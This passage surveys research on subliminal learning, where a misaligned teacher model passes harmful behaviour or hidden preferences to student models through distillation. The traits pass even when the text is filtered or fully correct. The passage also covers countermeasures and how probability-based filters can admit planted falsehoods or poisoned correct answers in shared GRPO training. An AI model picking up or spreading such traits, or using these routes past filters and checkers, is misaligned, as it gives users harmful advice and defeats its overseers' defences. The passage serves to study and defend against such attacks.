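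Students can pick up traits worse than a preference for cats in the same way. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained a teacher to give harmful advice on one narrow kind of task, then used it to train students on ordinary questions. For each of three training methods, they measured how often the student gave coherent but harmful answers. The original Llama model gave such answers 6.7% of the time, and its misaligned teachers did so 83.3% of the time.

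| Training method | Ordinary questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Student imitates the teacher's filtered answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Student writes, teacher scores each token | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Student matches the teacher's full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The middle row matters most here because it is on-policy distillation, in which the teacher writes none of the text. In a test on Qwen3-14B, Askin and colleagues also filtered out the student's own harmful answers before each update, discarding 15% to 20% of the text, and the student ended up just as misaligned. In the strictest test, the students learned the teacher's probabilities for the reference solutions to the maths problems. Neither model had written these solutions, and every answer was correct, so a perfect checker would have passed all of the text. The students still gave harmful answers 21.8% of the time. An aligned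 teacher also brought misaligned students back close to normal by the same methods.

Researchers disagree about how often this would happen in ordinary training. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the weights and leaves the rest frozen. The effect was strongest at a particular add-on size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. A Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but only in 12.9% with an empty one, against 8.9% before training. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the effect is typically absent when all the weights are trained, and adds that more data strengthens it. But Tang and colleagues produced it while training all the weights of a model with 160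 million parameters. The effect can therefore occur without LoRA, though LoRA seems to make it much more likely.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the preference transfers only between models with a common origin. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of training runs raised the preference above anything seen in control runs, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, 19% of runs did, typically by less than one point. Between Pythia and OLMo models, the preference transferred in 14% of runs, with a typical increase of 2.5 points. Those figures are for students that imitate text, whereas in on-policy distillation the preference transferred between different models in 26 of 30 pairs.

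This suggests that unrelated peers exchanging text are at much less risk than a student distilled from a relative. However, a compatibility gate favours peers whose writing is most like the learner's, and these may well be its relatives. Unrelated models aren't entirely safe either. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov and colleagues passed biases between model families through a data set of concise answers, and none of the defences they tried could reliably detect the bias in the data.

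Work on countermeasures has begun. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to find and block a hidden trait without knowing in advance what it is. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a training method that stopped a student from picking up its teacher's habit of answering in French but preserved much of the student's improvement on school-level maths problems.

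### What a filter also throws away

Many defences against bad text treat an answer as suspect if the learner assigns it low probability. But a solution to a problem the learner always fails usually contains a part that is unlikely under the learner, since otherwise the learner would have written it.

The safest setting is to accept no outside text. Liu, Ram and colleagues analysed a variant of GRPO in which peers share only their rewards. They prove that the learner's update does not directly reinforce a correct answer it never sampled, and that the update would be the same if any other correct answer took its place. The shared rewards show that a solution exists but not what it is. At the other extreme, admitting every borrowed answer in full left GRAFT's models worse off than training alone. The gate lies between the two and rejects unfamiliar answers whether or not they are right.

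The best threshold seems to depend on the learner. Blagoev and colleagues tried four settings of the F-TIS filter on failed answers. The strictest setting helped their 1.5-billion-parameter model most, especially early in training, while their 3-billion-parameter model did better with a looser one. They suggest that a weak model gains nothing from another model's random failures, but a stronger one can explore by learning from them. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search for LLM Step-Provers* (2025) trains a model to prove theorems step by step and drops both the steps the model considers least likely and those it considers most likely, on the grounds that the model has nothing left to learn from the most likely ones.

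A filter's effect also depends on whether it uses the average token probability or the probability of each token. One very improbable step barely lowers the average of a long solution, so a filter on the average admits the solution, and the learner can pick up the new step. The same filter would admit a planted falsehood in that place just as easily. A filter that rejects any answer containing a very improbable token blocks both the falsehood and the new step.

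When a checker is available, F-TIS avoids part of this dilemma by keeping every correct answer, however unlikely, and filtering only the incorrect ones. This protects the learner from another model's noise, but not from the attacks on shared GRPO training, because the poisoned answers in those attacks were correct.
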